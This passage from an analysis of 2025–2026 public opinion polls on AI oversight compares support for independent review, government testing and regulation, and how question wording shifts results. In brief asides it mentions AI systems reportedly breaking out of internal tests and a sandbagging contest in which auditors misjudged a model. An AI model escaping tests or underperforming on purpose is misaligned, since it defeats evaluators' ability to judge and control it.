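In Britain, *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) uses a poll by Parker's employer, the Ada Lovelace Institute, to argue for binding rules. YouGov names no client for its British poll, which followed reports of AI systems breaking out of internal tests. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a University of Pennsylvania survey that used a randomly recruited panel and asked one of the plainest questions.

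| Poll | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, June 2026 | Should independent evaluators have to review the most powerful systems before deployment? | 89% support, 11% oppose |
| Verasight | The same people | Should the federal government be able to block a system "found to pose a risk"? | 80% support |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely US voters, 10–11 June 2026 | Should government review before release be required or voluntary? | 65% required, 22% voluntary |
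| AI Policy Institute | The same people | Do you support government safety testing, given these arguments for and against? | 59% support, 23% oppose |
| Vigers and Lall | US adults, spring 2025 | Who should test AI systems before release? | 72% independent experts, 48% government, 37% each company |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 US adults, June–July 2026 | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 68% too little, 22% about right, 8% too much |
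| Parker | 1,928 UK adults, late 2025 | Do you support mandatory safety testing? | 82% support |
| YouGov | British public, 2026 | Which rules should exist to prevent such incidents? | 61% stricter regulation of testing, 42% independent audits before deployment, 24% self-regulation |

A required review doesn't necessarily give the government a veto. The AI Policy Institute asked about approval more directly in an early 2025 poll. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 73% supported safety requirements that included approval by a government board before deployment, while 7% preferred no regulation. Verasight asked about blocking a release after someone had already found a risk, which is easier to agree with.

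Few people want companies to regulate themselves. In Gallup's poll, 16% would let each company write its own rules. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between standards that companies set and check themselves and standards that the government sets and checks, 24% chose the companies and 62% chose the government. In Verasight's poll, 9% thought the industry's proposals for regulation were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies.

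Distrust of companies doesn't mean confidence in government. Verasight began its survey six days after the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5, and asked whom people trusted more to judge the model's safety. 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they didn't know enough to say. Independent experts lead in Gallup's results, and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that Americans most trust experts outside both government and the industry to regulate AI.

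None of these questions specified who would choose or pay the independent testers, so many of the 89% who want independent review may imagine something stricter than review by a firm the company hires itself.

### How wording changes the answer

Two American polls from June 2026 found different levels of support for external oversight of AI, but their questions differed. Verasight found 89% support for independent review in a question that mentioned no drawbacks. The AI Policy Institute found 59% support for government testing after telling people that critics feared too much government influence over companies and slower American AI development.

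Mentioning the costs may have contributed to the 30-point gap in support, but this comparison can't show how much because the questions differ in other ways too. The AI Policy Institute let people answer "not sure", and 18% did. Among those who gave an opinion, 72% were in favour (59 out of 82), which reduces the gap to 17 points. The questions also differ in who would do the testing, and Gallup's respondents preferred independent experts to the government by 24 points.

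In the British poll in Parker's article, 89% agreed that AI products should wait until they are proved safe, "even if this slows things down", and 38% agreed that it is important to keep up with other countries, "even if this means lighter rules". If the same people answered both questions, at least 27% agreed with both statements (89 + 38 − 100). A poll that included only one of the statements would miss this conflict.

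Other polls isolate the effect of wording better. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll that asked twice about the same ban on new local data centres. Support was 57% when the alternative was data centres without AI rules, and 38% when the alternative included safety rules. Verasight randomly assigned people to one of two versions of a question about moving half of AI companies' stock into a public fund. Its *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that naming Senator Bernie Sanders as the plan's sponsor lowered support from 69% to 64% overall, and from 59% to 48% among Republicans.

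The answer options also affect poll results. In Minderoo's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026), Australians' most popular choice was a "balanced" approach. When the pollsters removed that option, 69% chose strict rules over minimal ones. YouGov's 42% for independent audits probably looks low for a similar reason. People seem to have picked measures from a list, so someone who chose stricter government regulation may not have also picked audits. The 42% therefore doesn't show that Britons want audits half as much as Americans do.

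Majority support for oversight itself is fairly robust. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways and found between 59% and 78% support. After the University of Maryland showed people arguments on both sides, 79% still wanted AI that makes decisions to pass a government test before use. But support for shared international safety standards was only 55%, and 49% among Republicans, when the question warned that China might carry on without restrictions.

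The AI Policy Institute sometimes overstates its own results. It claims in one chart that among Republicans "every oversight measure tested clears 65%". In its full results, Republican support is 62% for required review and 61% for government-led standards.

### What these opinions can settle

The groups differ most on the government's role. In 2023, the company employees in the expert survey barely agreed that companies should notify a government before deployment, whereas two thirds of American voters now want compulsory government review. The groups also differ on speed. In their letter, staff ask for the ability to slow down, but in five American polls from 2026, between 55% and 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Because so many people doubt the industry's motives, the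 executives' signatures could make some of them trust the letter less.

Public opinion matters most to the argument about private power, because that argument depends on the public's consent. When Verasight asked who should have the final say if the government and a company disagree about safety, 49% chose the government and 16% chose the company. That gives compulsory oversight some democratic legitimacy, though 35% were unsure.

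Polls also help show which laws are politically feasible. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reports that 71% of Republican voters preferred mandatory testing in a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. A Republican legislator could probably support such a law without offending most of the party's voters. Many people may also accept the FRONTIER Act's limits on state laws. Half of the AI Policy Institute's respondents would let states regulate AI until Congress passes a law, and only 16% would bar states from regulating it at all.

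The large majority who want oversight may not care enough about it to change their votes. Navigator Research found that Americans want the federal government to give AI more priority, but still rank it below inflation and the economy. The gap between the parties also depends on the question. Democrats and Republicans were four points apart on independent review in Verasight's poll, but 22 points apart when the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done too little. Some Republicans may have heard that question as a criticism of President Trump.

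Support for oversight doesn't show whether it would work. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86% of respondents wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, but researchers don't yet know how to guarantee one. Independent review can also fail, because even skilled auditors can misjudge a model, as they did in the sandbagging contest.
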